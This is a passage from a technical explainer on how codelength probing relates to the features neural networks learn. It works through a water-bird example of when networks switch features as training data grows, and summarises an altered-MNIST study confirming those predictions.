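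*MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of models for document search, cites earlier evidence that language models from which gender is easier to extract show more gender bias when matching pronouns to people and classifying biographies. But a short code for a feature in a trained model doesn't prove that the model relies on that feature. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used codelength to measure two biases, one based on shared words and the other on negation, and found that methods for reducing a model's reliance on a bias can make that bias easier to extract. Codelength is therefore better evidence about which feature further training will favour than about which feature a finished model uses.

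### How more data changes the choice

With enough data, a network can abandon a simple feature for a more predictive one, as in the earlier example of water birds. The more predictive feature is not necessarily more reliable when conditions change. In their work on simplicity bias, Marty and colleagues predict when the network will switch. For each rule, they add the fixed part of its codelength to its loss per label times the number of labels, then pick the rule with the smallest total.

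Suppose there are three rules for recognising water birds in photographs taken at several locations. The first uses the water in the background, the second uses the bird's shape, and the third combines the shape with small details that reveal the location.

| Rule | Cost of the rule (bits) | Loss per label (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.50 |
| Shape | 2,000 | 0.30 |
| Shape and location | 20,000 | 0.10 |

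The background rule gives the shortest description up to 1,900/0.20 = 9,500 photographs, and the shape rule does from there up to 18,000/0.20 = 90,000. Beyond that, the network should use the location as well. Only the shape rule is reliable at a new location, so the best training set for new locations has between 9,500 and 90,000 photographs. Adding photographs from the same locations beyond 90,000 would make the network less reliable elsewhere, even as its error rate on familiar locations fell.

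Marty and colleagues tested the theory on altered MNIST images, where the label depended on whether the digit was small or large. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. A watermark at the edge of the image was more predictive than the digit, but using it required learning many patterns. To estimate the description length of each rule, they shuffled all the other features in the training data, plotted loss against the amount of training data, and computed the area between the curve and its final level.

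They then trained networks on datasets of different sizes and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images to see how far accuracy fell. The dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. Adding noise to the colour made networks stop relying on it at smaller dataset sizes, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that a larger collection of watermarks would delay the switch from the digit to the watermark.

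The theory assumes that each rule uses its own separate feature, so it predicts a sudden switch, but the real networks changed gradually. Marty and colleagues expect natural tasks, which have many partly useful features, to be harder to predict. They calculated codelengths for whole networks trained from random weights.

A researcher cannot tell from a layer's codelength for a single set of labels which feature shortened the code. If water birds always appear against water and land birds against land, labelling the photographs by bird type or by background gives the same labels, and therefore the same codelength at every layer. Distinguishing the two features requires photographs in which they disagree. A researcher can train the probe on the original data, measure its loss on such photographs without further training, and compare layers by how much the loss rises.
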